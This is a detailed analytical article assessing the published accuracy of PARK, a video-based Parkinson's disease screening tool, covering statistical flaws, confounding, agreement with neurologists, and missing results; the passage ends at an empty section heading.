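The margins of error for the internal test are probably too narrow because Islam and colleagues treated its 162 sessions as independent. The sessions came from 124 people, and results from two recordings of the same person tend to be right or wrong together. This problem hardly affects the home test, where only one session was a repeat.

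PARK's score is also meant to be a probability of PD. The Brier score, a measure of how accurate such predictions are, is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for PD, 0 otherwise). Perfect predictions would score 0, and always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. PARK scored 0.149. Its predictions below 0.10 and above 0.80 matched the observed frequency of PD well, but those between 0.3 and 0.6 were less reliable. These results apply to groups in which 55% of sessions came from people with PD. PD is far rarer in the general public, so a score of 0.8 there would mean a much lower probability than 80%.

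### Did PARK do worse at home?

Islam and colleagues report that sensitivity was significantly lower at home than in the internal test, and that PPV was significantly lower at home than in either of the other tests, with p-values below 0.001 for all three comparisons. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. The data do not support p-values this small.

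The PPV was lower at home because people with PD provided only 45% of the sessions there, compared with 59% in the internal test. If the share at home had also been 59%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would have been about 85%, higher than in the internal test.

The p-values come from a misuse of the Mann–Whitney test. This test compares two sets of independent observations by checking how often a value from one set exceeds a value from the other, but Islam and colleagues applied it to bootstrapped results. In bootstrapping, a computer draws sessions at random from a test group, returning each one before the next draw, until it has a new group of the original size. It then recalculates the sensitivity. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each group.

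The spread of those 1,000 values is a good basis for a margin of error. But all the values for the home test come from the same 30 sessions with PD, and the Mann–Whitney test treats each value as a new observation. Generating more values can therefore shrink the p-value even without new sessions. The table shows roughly what to expect for the difference between sensitivities of 86.5% and 83.3%.

| Resamples per group | Approximate p-value |
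|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | Below 10⁻³⁰ |

The number of patients is the same in every row. Standard comparisons give p-values of about 0.7 for 83 out of 96 against 25 out of 30, and about 0.5 and 0.7 for the two differences in PPV. Islam and colleagues' p-value of 0.38 for the 2.4-point difference in sensitivity between the two external tests is hard to explain, because with 1,000 resamples that difference should also have looked highly significant.

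The study therefore does not show whether PARK works worse at home. A test with 30 sessions from people with PD could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

### Earlier, higher figures

Islam and colleagues report 88.0% accuracy in the abstract of their UFNet paper. This figure comes from 162 participants held out from training and excludes the few results that the software withheld. The published margin of error, 0.3 points, reflects only the variation from retraining the model. A margin based on the number of sessions would be about 4.6 points.

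UFNet had a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 92.0% with no results withheld. In 2026, PARK had a higher sensitivity (83–87%) but a lower specificity (71–78%). Changing the cut-off can raise sensitivity and lower specificity, but it does not affect the AUROC, which fell from 0.93 to 0.85–0.87. The share of people with PD does not explain the lower accuracy either. With its sensitivity and specificity from the home test, PARK would still be right about 80% of the time in a group with the same share of PD as in 2024.

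The two studies used different training data and different test groups, so the drop from 88% to 80% does not measure how one model's accuracy changes on new people. The group's smile model allows a more direct comparison, because Adnan and colleagues tested the same method inside and outside its original setting. Within that setting, they used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the participants into ten parts, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. They then tested it on people from a US clinic and from homes in Bangladesh.

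| | Cross-validation | US clinic | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 827 | 75 | 149 |
| People with PD | 195 | 47 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 87.9% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| Sensitivity | 76.8% | 84.9% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 71.2% | 86.3% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Published margin for accuracy | ± 0.1 | ± 1.1 | ± 0.5 |
| Margin for this many people | ± 2.2 | ± 9.1 | ± 5.8 |

The model's accuracy was almost as high in Bangladesh as in cross-validation, but its AUROC fell as much there as in the US clinic. Accuracy is misleading here because only 14 of the 149 people in Bangladesh had PD, so calling everyone healthy would have been right 90.6% of the time. The low share of PD also meant that most positive results there were wrong. Participants in Bangladesh averaged 41 years old, compared with 61.5 in the training data, so many of those without PD were probably young and easy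 to classify.

Performance fell more for the version that added disgust and surprise. Its accuracy fell from 89.5% in cross-validation to 71.7% in the US clinic and 79.2% in Bangladesh, and its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72 in the clinic. A team that had no external data and chose by accuracy would have picked this version.

Adnan and colleagues may also have used the external data when they chose the smile-only model. They write that it performed best "in both cross-validation and external test sets", but also that they chose a model before testing whether it generalised. If the external results did influence the choice, the 79.6% is slightly too high, because the model was selected partly for how well it did on those same people.

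The Rochester group has favoured the higher figure in its publicity. *Say Cheese to Detect Parkinson's*, ROC HCI's announcement of the published smile study, opens with an accuracy of 88%. In the preprint, that is the result for people from the same sources as the training data.

Other tools have also lost accuracy on new data. Islam and colleagues tried the smile and speech parts of UFNet on 283 short YouTube videos from a public dataset that included 16 people with PD. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the same two tasks on their own held-out data. This was a demanding test because the people in the videos were not performing PARK's tasks. *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson's disease using nocturnal breathing signals* reports an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out data and 0.85 on external data for a model evaluated on data from 7,671 people.

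### Recruitment sites that reveal the diagnosis

Some models lose accuracy on new people because part of what they learned had nothing to do with PD. If most patients record themselves in one place and most healthy people in another, a model can learn to tell the two groups apart by the lighting, the microphone or the background noise.

The smile model's training data carried this risk. It came from people recording at home, 11% of whom had PD, and people at a PD care facility, 83% of whom did. Guessing PD for everyone at the facility and no PD for everyone at home would have been right for 734 of the 835 people, or 87.9%, the same accuracy that Adnan and colleagues report for their model. But the model was detecting more than location. Its AUROC of 0.89 is well above the 0.78 that this guess would achieve, and it still had some success in the US clinic, where people with and without PD came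 from the same source.

UFNet's data had a similar problem. In their 2024 paper, Islam and colleagues list 438 participants from homes (9% with PD), 198 from a clinic (46%) and 209 from a wellness centre (68%). Ranking participants by source alone gives an AUROC of 0.81. The held-out participants came from the same three sources, so UFNet's 0.93 on held-out data is less impressive than it seems, although this does not prove that UFNet used clues about where participants came from.

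PARK's external tests largely avoid this problem, because people with PD and their caregivers recorded at the same centre in the supervised test, and everyone recorded at home in the home test. Anything PARK had learned about locations during training would have helped it little in either test, which is a good reason to trust the 80% more than the earlier 88%.

### Younger controls

PD mainly affects older people, and age also changes faces, voices and movements. When the controls (people without PD) are younger than the patients, a model can score well partly by estimating age. In the UFNet data, 40% of participants with PD were 70 or older, compared with 14% of the controls.

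di Biase, Pecoraro and Bugamelli (2025), in *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson’s Disease*, summarise a study that allows a rough estimate of the effect. Its researchers analysed movement videos of 82 people with PD and 61 controls and found an AUROC of 0.91. After they used propensity matching, which pairs patients with controls who have similar characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.85.

Smartphone studies have the same problem. mPower, one of the largest, collected walking, voice, tapping and memory tests from about 9,500 people. *Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity* cites an analysis by Straczkiewicz and colleagues, who found that ignoring age, sex and other illnesses can substantially distort mPower results.

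PARK only partly avoids this. For the internal test, Islam and colleagues balanced ages across the whole group, but not separately for people with and without PD. About 29% of the group was under 50, when PD is rare, so most of these younger people were probably controls. The researchers do not describe matching by age in the external tests. In the supervised test, many of the caregivers were probably the patients' spouses, which would have kept the ages similar.

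### The same person in training and test data

Many studies collect several recordings from each participant. If researchers divide these recordings at random, one person's voice or movements can end up in both the training and test data. The model can then give the right answer just by recognising the person.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes a way to detect this "identity confounding" and applies it to data from digital studies of PD. The researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the participants, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label. The new labels are unrelated to the disease, so without identity confounding the model should do no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. If its average AUROC across shuffles is higher, it must be recognising individuals.

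The effect can be large. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* divided movement data by recording and trained a model to identify the child, which it did correctly every time. In PD research, Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a study of brain scans in which dividing the data by image slice instead of by person inflated accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Accuracy was about 67% when the data were divided by person.

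PARK and UFNet were both tested on people whose data was not used to train them. Islam and colleagues put all of a participant's sessions in either the training set or the test set, and excluded anyone with earlier PARK sessions from the external studies. Adnan and colleagues kept everyone from the US clinic and Bangladesh out of their training data.

### Healthy controls and treated patients

A test's accuracy depends on which patients and controls it has to tell apart, which is called the spectrum effect. The controls in PARK's external tests had no known movement disorder, so its 78% specificity at home does not apply to people waiting to see a neurologist.

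Suppose half the people without PD in that waiting room have no movement disorder and the other half have a condition that resembles PD. If PARK correctly ruled out PD in 78% of the first group but only 50% of the second, its overall specificity would be 64%. The 50% is hypothetical, because Islam and colleagues did not test PARK on people with these conditions.

Few researchers have tested whether video tools can distinguish PD from similar diseases. In the review by di Biase and colleagues, one walking analysis distinguished PD from spinocerebellar degeneration, another disease that impairs movement, with 86% accuracy. Several walking studies in the same review report more than 93% accuracy in distinguishing PD patients from healthy controls. These figures are only loosely comparable because the studies used different methods and patients.

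The patients already had a diagnosis, unlike the people a screening test has to find. In the UFNet data, participants who reported how long they had been diagnosed had lived with the diagnosis for an average of 6.6 years. More advanced disease usually produces clearer signs, which would make the test look more sensitive than it would be in screening.

Treatment has the opposite effect, because PD medication reduces the signs. Di Biase and colleagues cite a study in which video measurements were about as good as human raters at detecting whether a patient's medication was working. PARK might therefore miss some treated patients whom it would have caught before treatment. Without a study of untreated, undiagnosed people, no one can tell which effect is larger. PARK correctly classified 84% of sessions from people in the mildest Hoehn and Yahr stage, but the 95% interval runs from 65% to 100%.

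### Self-reported diagnoses

Of PARK's 1,865 participants, 59% reported their own PD status, including 290 of the 670 recorded as having PD. Some may wrongly believe they have PD, and others may have it without knowing. Such errors usually make a good test look less accurate than it is, because a correct result is counted as wrong when the participant's label is wrong.

Across their three test groups, Islam and colleagues found an accuracy of 77.8% in 63 sessions with self-reported labels and 80.9% in 257 sessions with clinically confirmed labels. The difference could easily be due to chance, but 63 sessions were too few to detect a moderate effect.

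In both external tests, a specialist had confirmed every PD diagnosis, but the controls had no such examination, so some could have had undiagnosed PD. When two doctoral students reviewed PARK's 38 false alarms, they saw signs resembling PD in 23 of them. This is weak evidence that PARK was right, because the students reviewed only its errors, and nobody knows how often they would have seen similar signs in people PARK had correctly cleared. Undiagnosed PD is also too rare in the general population to explain many of these cases. It may be more common among people who volunteer because they are worried about symptoms, and among the 127 participants who carry the LRRK2 variant but have no diagnosis.

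### Two reviews with opposite verdicts

In September 2026, Pinto Neto and Pinho published a review of 264 studies that used machine learning to detect PD from voice, movement, brain scans and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3%. The reviewers rated 98.1% of the studies at high risk of bias and none at low risk. Only 20 studies (7.6%) tested their model on an independent cohort or dataset.

Eleven months earlier, di Biase and colleagues had reviewed 45 studies of video tools and judged them much more favourably. For each of four aspects, they rated the risk of bias as low in 69% to 72% of the studies and unclear in the rest.

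The difference is mainly due to the checklist. Di Biase and colleagues used QUADAS-2, which covers how a study selected its patients, carried out the test, established the true diagnosis and handled the timing and flow of patients. It has no section on how researchers built and evaluated a model. A study can therefore receive good ratings even if the researchers trained a complex network on a handful of people and tested it on the same dataset. One study in the review reported 100% accuracy with 13 people with PD and 13 controls. Another built its classifier from one video of a patient and one of a healthy person.

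Pinto Neto and Pinho used PROBAST, a checklist for prediction models that includes a section on analysis. That section alone accounts for every high-risk rating in their review. They applied it strictly, so a single unfavourable answer put a study at high risk, and one of the questions was whether the study had external validation. When they dropped that question, 81.4% of studies were still at high risk. When they also dropped the question on sample size, 45.1% were.

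The sample-size rule requires at least ten participants per measurement for models that work from a list of measurements. PARK's paper appeared too late for the review, but PARK starts with 1,196 measurements, 1,024 of them from speech, so it would need almost 12,000 participants. Unless the researchers had removed most of the measurements before training, PARK would fail despite its two external tests. The 98.1% therefore shows how rarely studies meet a strict standard, not how many of their results are wrong.

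Where the two checklists overlap, the reviews' ratings are closer. Pinto Neto and Pinho rated the selection of participants as low risk in 57% of studies, and di Biase and colleagues did so in 69%. The 69% looks generous, because one QUADAS-2 question is whether a study avoided comparing known patients with known healthy people, and many of the diagnostic studies in the video review made that comparison. The reviews differ more on how studies established the true diagnosis. Di Biase and colleagues rated the risk as low in 72% of studies, whereas Pinto Neto and Pinho rated it as unclear in 81%, often because the studies did not explain who had made the diagnosis or how.

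Risk-of-bias ratings depend on the reviewers' judgement as well as the checklist. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease*, also used PROBAST and rated 23.9% of 117 studies at low risk of bias. They still found serious problems in the voice studies. More than half relied on one dataset of 31 people, 23 of whom had PD, and the same speech samples often appeared in both the training and the test data.

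Both main reviews have limits. Pinto Neto and Pinho assessed a sample of the eligible studies, chosen mainly by how often other researchers had cited them, and one reviewer checked each study's ratings. Di Biase and colleagues searched only one database. They also use "external validation" to mean checking a video measurement against another instrument, such as a motion-capture system. This check can show that a camera measures a step correctly, but not that a model recognises PD in new patients.

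The harsher review is the better guide to how far to trust a published accuracy figure, because it examines the problems that reduce accuracy on new people. Ten of its 20 externally validated studies allowed a direct comparison, and performance on the new data fell in eight and rose slightly in two. One voice model's AUROC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78, and a brain-scan model's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points. Ten studies are too few to predict how much performance a typical model would lose.

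### What researchers should report

Readers can spot these problems only if researchers describe their methods fully. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* sets out the plan for STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for studies of AI-based diagnostic tests. Its developers argued that researchers had published much of the evidence for these tests without an AI-specific reporting standard, which made the studies hard to judge or compare.

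STARD-AI builds on STARD 2015. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* outlines the older checklist, under which researchers should define the test and the reference standard, give the time between them and show in a diagram what happened to every participant. STARD-AI adds details of the datasets, the algorithm and possible bias against particular groups. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models more generally, and researchers using it should report how they chose the sample size, handled missing data, developed the model and measured its performance, including its calibration.

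Pinto Neto and Pinho also ask researchers to state how many people they tested, not just how many recordings, and how many of those people had PD. They also ask them to report the results of every model they tried, because the best result from many attempts is partly due to luck.

Islam and colleagues meet many of these requirements in their 2026 paper. They describe the diagnostic criteria, separate the participants properly, report calibration and give margins of error based on the test sessions. They also state how many participants lacked a complete set of recordings. The 80% accuracy excludes these people, although someone who tries the test at home and gets no result has not been screened.

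## Do the tools agree with neurologists, and do neurologists agree with each other?

PARK's accuracy figures are calculated as if a doctor's diagnosis, or a participant's report of one, were always correct. But doctors make mistakes and often disagree, especially about how severe a sign is. The best tapping software comes close to matching neurologists' severity scores, partly because neurologists agree with each other's scores only about half the time. There is much less evidence on whether software recognises PD itself as well as specialists do, and PARK's comparison with specialists covered only 30 people.

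### Neurologists' scores for the same videos

In 2023, Islam and colleagues asked three neurologists to independently score 489 finger-tapping videos using the MDS-UPDRS. The videos came from 250 people, most of whom had recorded themselves at home. Any two neurologists gave the same score only 51% of the time, and all three agreed on 31% of the videos. Most disagreements were small, with an average difference of 0.53 points between two neurologists. They differed by at least two points on 38 videos, but in 27 of those cases, none of the three had marked the video as difficult to rate, so poor recordings do not explain most of the larger disagreements.

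The researchers still describe the agreement as excellent, because the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.88. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between patients, as opposed to differences between raters. It equals 1 if the raters always give the same score. Suppose two raters score three patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
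|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Rater B always scores one point higher than the other rater. An ordinary correlation still equals 1, because a constant difference between raters doesn't affect it. An ICC that counts the difference as disagreement is 0.67 for one rater's scores and 0.80 for the average of the two, because averaging reduces the effect of differences between raters.

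The 0.88 is almost certainly the ICC for the average of all three neurologists' ratings. If the ICC for one rater is r, the ICC for the average of three is 3r / (1 + 2r), so 0.88 corresponds to about 0.71 for one neurologist. Two other measures of agreement in the study support this. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, and the average correlation between pairs of neurologists was 0.72. A patient usually sees one neurologist, so 0.71 is the more useful figure.

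Islam and colleagues then trained a model to predict the scores from hand-tracking measurements and tested it on people whose videos were not used to train it. Two non-specialists with MDS-UPDRS certification also rated the videos. One had no medical training beyond a first degree, and the other was a second-year neurology resident. The correct score was the one that at least two of the three neurologists had chosen, or the rounded average if all three differed. The last row of the table shows the result of giving every video a 1, the most common score, based on the published distribution of scores.

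| Rater | Compared with | Average error (points) | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neurologist | Another neurologist | 0.53 | 51% |
| Model | Neurologists' combined score | 0.58 | 51% |
| Certified non-specialists | Neurologists' combined score | 0.83 | 36% |
| Always answering 1 | Neurologists' combined score | 0.76 | 37% |

The model did better than the certified non-specialists, but so did giving every case a score of 1. The non-specialists' scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the neurologists' combined score, so they could tell mild from severe cases and may have just used the scale differently. The model also had an advantage because it was trained on the same three neurologists' scores and could learn their scoring patterns.

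The comparison with neurologists is also biased towards the model, because a combined score is a steadier target than one colleague's opinion. The average neurologist was 0.27 points away from the combined score, but that figure is too low because each neurologist's own score helped determine the combined one. The model's error is therefore probably between 0.05 and 0.31 points larger than a neurologist's. Its most common mistake, which would matter in early disease, was giving a score of 1 to videos that the neurologists had scored as normal. It did this for 63% of those videos.

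### Newer scoring tools

In *Interpretable and Granular Video-Based Quantification of Motor Characteristics* (2025), Zarrat Ehsan, Tangermann and colleagues improved on this method using 485 tapping videos of 74 people with PD. Their model gave the same score as the clinician in 56% of videos, compared with 47.5% for the 2023 method retrained on the same videos.

Much of the gain came from measuring the distance between the fingertips, divided by palm length, instead of the angle at the wrist that PARK uses. If the wrist, thumb and index finger line up from the camera's viewpoint, the angle stays close to zero however wide the person taps. With the same type of classifier, accuracy was 56% using distances and 51% using angles.

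The model was within one point of the clinician's score in 94% of videos. Developers often call this "acceptable accuracy", but the measure is lenient because the scale has only five scores. Always choosing the most common score would have come within one point in 84% of these videos. The review *From phenotype to biology* cites an acceptable accuracy of 88% for another tapping tool, FastEval Parkinsonism, but that figure is hard to interpret without a similar baseline.

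Some of the model's apparent errors may be clinicians' errors. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues asked a new assessor to rescore the 27 videos on which the model's score differed from the original clinician's by more than one point, without seeing either score. The new score matched the model's in nine cases and the clinician's in five, and fell between them in the other 13. However, they did not rescore videos on which the model and clinician had agreed, where both could have been wrong.

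They also found that amplitude decrement did not increase steadily with the clinician's score, even though it is one of the scale's criteria. This may be because severely affected patients make such small taps from the start that the taps can't shrink much further. Irregular speed and amplitude influenced the model's predictions more than decrement did.

In *Computer vision quantification of whole-body Parkinsonian bradykinesia using a large multi-site population*, Morinan, Dushin and colleagues (2023) tested a broader tool on 628 people with PD at five sites in the UK and the US. The tool scores five hand and leg movements on each side of the body, for a total of 0 to 40. Agreement between the tool and human raters (ICC) was 0.74 overall but only 0.36 at one site, where patients had milder disease and the raters were trained researchers instead of clinicians.

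The model's scores for patients at that site averaged 9.9 points, compared with 7.2 from the raters. The model tends to overestimate mild disease, partly because any error on a true score of 0 must be an overestimate. The ICC also falls when patients are more alike, even if the errors stay the same size. The low ICC is a concern for screening because many people with undiagnosed PD would also have mild signs.

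Results from walking videos are more mixed. *Gait video-based prediction of unified Parkinson's disease rating scale score* (Eguchi, Takigawa and colleagues, 2023) used 737 videos of 74 patients at a Japanese hospital to predict scores on an older version of the motor scale, which has a maximum of 108. The neural network predicted the total score from ten seconds of walking, with an average error of 6.9 points. The table shows R², the share of the variation in neurologists' scores that the predictions explained.

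| Signs | R² |
|---|---|
| Posture, balance, walking and rising from a chair | 0.77 |
| Bradykinesia | 0.56 |
| Rigidity | 0.46 |
| Tremor | 0.0 |
| Total motor score | 0.59 |

The network had little chance of detecting tremor, because it received 16 frames from each ten-second clip, or fewer than two a second, and a rest tremor has four to six cycles a second. The result for rigidity is more surprising, because a camera cannot record rigidity. The network may have inferred it from how severe the disease looked overall. It may also have recognised patients, because Eguchi and colleagues divided the data by video and not by person, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test data. All the R² values could therefore be too high.

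The same caution applies to broader claims. *From phenotype to biology* describes a system by Zhu and colleagues that scores every item of MDS-UPDRS Part III, although it can only estimate rigidity indirectly. In a study using 2,610 videos of 149 patients, its agreement with clinicians was good to excellent for most items.

### Lower scores on video than in person

Raters who watch a video tend to give lower scores than raters in the room. Erb, Karlin and colleagues (2020), in *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations*, compared live and video ratings on MDS-UPDRS Part III, excluding rigidity, in studies of people with PD. The video raters' total was 4.64 points lower on average. Their scores were 3.35 points lower for bradykinesia and 2.18 lower for tremor, but almost the same for posture and walking.

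The video raters were different people from the live raters, so they might have been more lenient. To check this, Erb and colleagues asked the live raters to rescore a random selection of their own examinations from video about ten months after the study ended. Their video scores were 2.96 points lower than their live scores, so video probably accounts for much of the gap. The video raters also did not know when patients had taken their medication, which may explain some of the rest.

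A model trained on video ratings will learn these lower scores as correct. Good agreement among video raters would not reveal the problem, because they would all tend to score too low. A patient examined in a clinic one month and scored from video the next could seem to have improved by four or five points without any real change. Slight slowness or tremor that would score 1 in person might also score 0 on video, which would make early disease harder to detect.

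Islam and colleagues trained their tapping model on video ratings, so it probably has this bias. Morinan and colleagues avoided it by using scores from routine in-person examinations. PARK's yes-or-no result is less exposed to the bias because PARK was trained on diagnoses rather than severity scores.

Timing also limits how well two ratings can agree. In one of Erb and colleagues' studies, 26 people whose symptoms varied with their medication repeated a set of tasks over about six hours. The severity of arm tremor changed at least twice in 67% of the half-hour periods examined. For such patients, a home recording and a clinic examination an hour apart could give different but accurate scores.

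### PARK against three specialists

In their 2026 validation, Islam and colleagues asked three movement disorder specialists from the University of Rochester to decide from PARK's recordings whether each of 30 participants showed signs consistent with a parkinsonian disorder. The specialists saw the tapping, smile and speech videos but did not have the participants' medical histories and could not examine them.

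The paper by Islam and colleagues describes the ground truth both as the specialists' majority vote and as the participants' confirmed diagnoses, but only the diagnoses fit the reported figures. Pairs of specialists agreed 82.2% of the time, which means that all three agreed on 22 people and split two to one on the other eight. A majority vote would therefore match 82 of their 90 judgements, or 91.1%, but the paper reports that single specialists agreed with the ground truth 81.1% of the time.

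Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors judge 100 people and agree on 80. If each diagnoses PD in 50 people, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each diagnoses PD in 80 people, chance agreement rises to 68%, so kappa falls to 0.38.

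The published percentages fit a group of 22 people with PD and eight without. The counts and the individual specialists' kappas below are calculated from those percentages.

| | Flagged, of 22 with PD | Cleared, of 8 without PD | Correct, of 30 | Kappa with the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 21 | 3 | 24 | 0.39 |
| Specialist 2 | 21 | 5 | 26 | 0.63 |
| Specialist 3 | 17 | 6 | 23 | 0.47 |
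| PARK | 19 | 6 | 25 | 0.59 |

PARK agreed with the diagnoses more closely than the specialists did on average (mean kappa 0.50) but less closely than specialist 2, although Islam and colleagues write that PARK had the strongest agreement. They also emphasise PARK's higher specificity, which was measured in eight people without Parkinson's. PARK correctly classified one more of them than specialist 2 and the same number as specialist 3.

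The specialists may have flagged more people because they were judging whether each person showed signs of parkinsonism, which can occur without PD. A specialist who correctly noticed those signs in someone without PD would still have been marked wrong. Specialists may also prefer a false alarm to a missed case when they cannot examine the person. Islam and colleagues suggest this second explanation and note that the specialists would have done better in person.

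PARK agreed with a single specialist 73.3% of the time (kappa 0.31), while two specialists agreed with each other 82% of the time (kappa 0.52). This difference does not show that PARK was less accurate, because two equally accurate judges can make mistakes about different people. If their errors were unrelated, accuracy alone would produce about 72% agreement, both between PARK and a specialist and between two specialists. PARK's agreement with specialists was close to that figure, but the specialists' agreement with each other was well above it. The specialists therefore seem to have misjudged the same people, while PARK made different mistakes. If a larger study confirmed this, PARK could be useful as a second opinion even if it were no more accurate than a specialist.

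Thirty people are far too few to show that PARK is as good as a specialist. PARK's accuracy of 83.7% has a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Islam and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between PARK and the specialists, but a study this small could easily miss a large difference. They estimate that a study would need about 775 samples to show non-inferiority, meaning that PARK is at most three percentage points less accurate than the specialists.

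Even 775 samples may be too few, because that estimate assumes that the differences seen in the 30 people would persist, including PARK's lead of about two points in accuracy over the average specialist. If the two were equally accurate, the standard formula gives roughly 2,300.

### Is PARK's 80% the same as a doctor's 80%?

A meta-analysis of studies published between 1988 and 2014 found that doctors' diagnoses of PD were 80.6% accurate when checked by autopsy. *Neuropathological correlates of parkinsonian disorders in a large Dutch autopsy series* uses this figure as a benchmark. Movement disorder experts were 79.6% accurate at the first assessment and 83.9% accurate after following the patient, while doctors who were mostly not experts were 73.8% accurate. The experts' figures are imprecise, with a plausible range of 46% to 95% for the first assessment. PARK's accuracy in the home test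 was 80.6%, the same as the overall figure for doctors.

The matching figures come from different tasks. The doctors mostly had to distinguish PD from diseases that resemble it, whereas PARK mostly had to distinguish people with PD from people with no known movement disorder. *Validating the Accuracy of Parkinson's Disease Clinical Diagnosis* (di Biase, Pecoraro and Di Lazzaro, 2025) shows how much this difference matters. In the UK brain bank records it analysed, autopsy confirmed PD in 852 of the 1,048 people diagnosed with it during life, or 81%. The most common finding in the other 196 was dementia with Lewy bodies, followed by multiple system atrophy, Alzheimer's disease and damaged blood vessels in the brain.

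They also calculated accuracy after adding 1,242 people who had been considered healthy during life:

| People diagnosed with PD | PD confirmed at autopsy | Accuracy with healthy people added |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,048 | 81% | 91% |
| 81 diagnosed within three years of first symptoms | 57% | 97% |

Accuracy is very high in the second row, even though almost half the PD diagnoses were wrong, because there were 15 times as many healthy people as patients. PARK's 80% comes from a comparison closer to the last column, where the doctors did much better.

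The doctors also rarely mistook a healthy person for someone with PD. Of 1,288 people whose brains were normal at autopsy, only five had received a PD diagnosis. In PARK's home test, eight of 37 sessions from people without PD produced a false alarm. This comparison is biased against PARK, because most of the people with normal brains probably never had a reason to see a neurologist, while PARK assessed everyone who took the test. But a screening programme would also test mostly healthy people.

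The studies also used different standards of truth. The autopsy studies could reveal doctors' mistakes, but PARK's validation treated the clinical diagnosis as correct. If a specialist diagnosed PD in someone who really had multiple system atrophy, and PARK flagged that person, its answer counted as correct. A study designed this way cannot show that PARK is more accurate than specialists.

Newer autopsy studies report higher accuracy for doctors, partly because they define a correct diagnosis differently. *Pathology and Genetics in a Global Cohort of Parkinsonian Disorders* reports that 92.0% of people diagnosed with PD or a related dementia had Lewy body disease, the brain changes that PD shares with dementia with Lewy bodies. For PD without dementia, the figure was 90.4%. Di Biase and colleagues instead counted dementia with Lewy bodies as a misdiagnosis. Accepting the cases in which it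 was the only finding would have raised their accuracy figure from 81% to about 85%. The Dutch series found 89.3% accuracy for the MDS criteria, but its researchers could use everything known about each patient up to death, including information a doctor wouldn't have at a first appointment.

Early diagnosis is much less certain. *Low clinical diagnostic accuracy of early vs advanced Parkinson disease* (2014) found that only 26% of PD diagnoses were correct in people who had not taken PD medication or had not clearly responded to it. This group is unusually hard to diagnose, because a poor response is a sign of another disease. An update, *Clinical Diagnostic Accuracy of Early/Advanced Parkinson Disease* (2021), reports a sensitivity of 82.6% and a specificity of 86.0% for probable PD diagnosed at the first visit. These figures look similar to PARK's, but they were measured against autopsy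 results.

For many people, the realistic alternative to PARK is a family doctor. *Parkinson's disease*, a review of diagnosis in primary care, cites a UK study in which primary care doctors had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 79.1%. Specialists had a higher sensitivity (93.5%) but a lower specificity (64.5%), as did two of the three specialists with PARK's videos. The review also cites a study that examined 402 people in South Wales who were taking PD medication. Only 53% probably had PD, and 29% had essential tremor.

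PARK's sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 78% at home can't be fairly compared with the primary care doctors' results, even if they seem good beside them, because those doctors were judging patients with symptoms, many of whom had other conditions. A fair comparison would require PARK and primary care doctors to assess the same patients before a specialist diagnosed them.

*Using sustained vowels to identify patients with mild Parkinson's disease* reports a small study closer to PARK's task, in which neurologists who did not specialise in movement disorders tried to distinguish people with PD from healthy people. They classified 87% of 82 people correctly. Among 20 people with mild PD and 20 healthy people, their accuracy fell to 68%, and they missed eight of the 20 patients. Mild PD is therefore hard for general neurologists to recognise, even when they only have to distinguish it from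 good health. PARK might do as well or better, but its results in the mildest group are too imprecise to tell.

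## Does accuracy hold across homes, cameras and groups of people?

PARK's accuracy of about 80% applies only to people who submitted usable recordings of all three tasks, and half the participants did not. Among those who did, accuracy was similar for good and flawed recordings. Accuracy was slightly lower for women and for non-white users, but the study was too small to show whether those gaps are real. Almost all the participants lived in the United States.

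### People who get no result

In the 2026 validation by Islam and colleagues, only 915 of the 1,865 participants (49%) had the complete set of recordings that PARK needs to produce a score. The share was 45% among people with PD (300 of 670) and 51% among people without it (615 of 1,195). A gap this size would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006), but it may be due to differences between the eight studies rather than the disease.

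The published accuracy excludes everyone who didn't get a score. Suppose 100 people with PD take the test at home and 62 get a score, the same share as in PARK's internal test (124 of 200). With a sensitivity of 83%, PARK would flag 52, wrongly clear 10 and give no result to the other 38. The reported sensitivity would still be 83%, even though the test found only 52 of the 100 patients.

Accuracy would also be lower if the missing people were included and proved harder to classify. If PARK had scored the 76 missing people in the internal test and done no better than guessing on them, its accuracy on that test would have been about 69% instead of 80%. The real figure is unknown, but Islam and colleagues note that people with advanced PD may struggle to complete the tasks or stay steadily in view. Accuracy was 91% at Hoehn and Yahr stage 2 and 73% at stage 3, though the stage 3 figure is based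 on only about 11 sessions, judging by its margin of error.

One automatic check could exclude people because of their symptoms. The software discards any recording whose length is more than three standard deviations from the average for that task, and someone with severe bradykinesia takes longer to tap ten times. The limit is wide, so it probably affects few people.

A finished product could give a result to more than half its users, partly because people worried about their symptoms have more reason than research volunteers to repeat a failed recording. Islam and colleagues plan to add checks that show users what went wrong and prompt them to try again. They also suggest extending UFNet to work when some tasks are missing.

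### Flawed recordings

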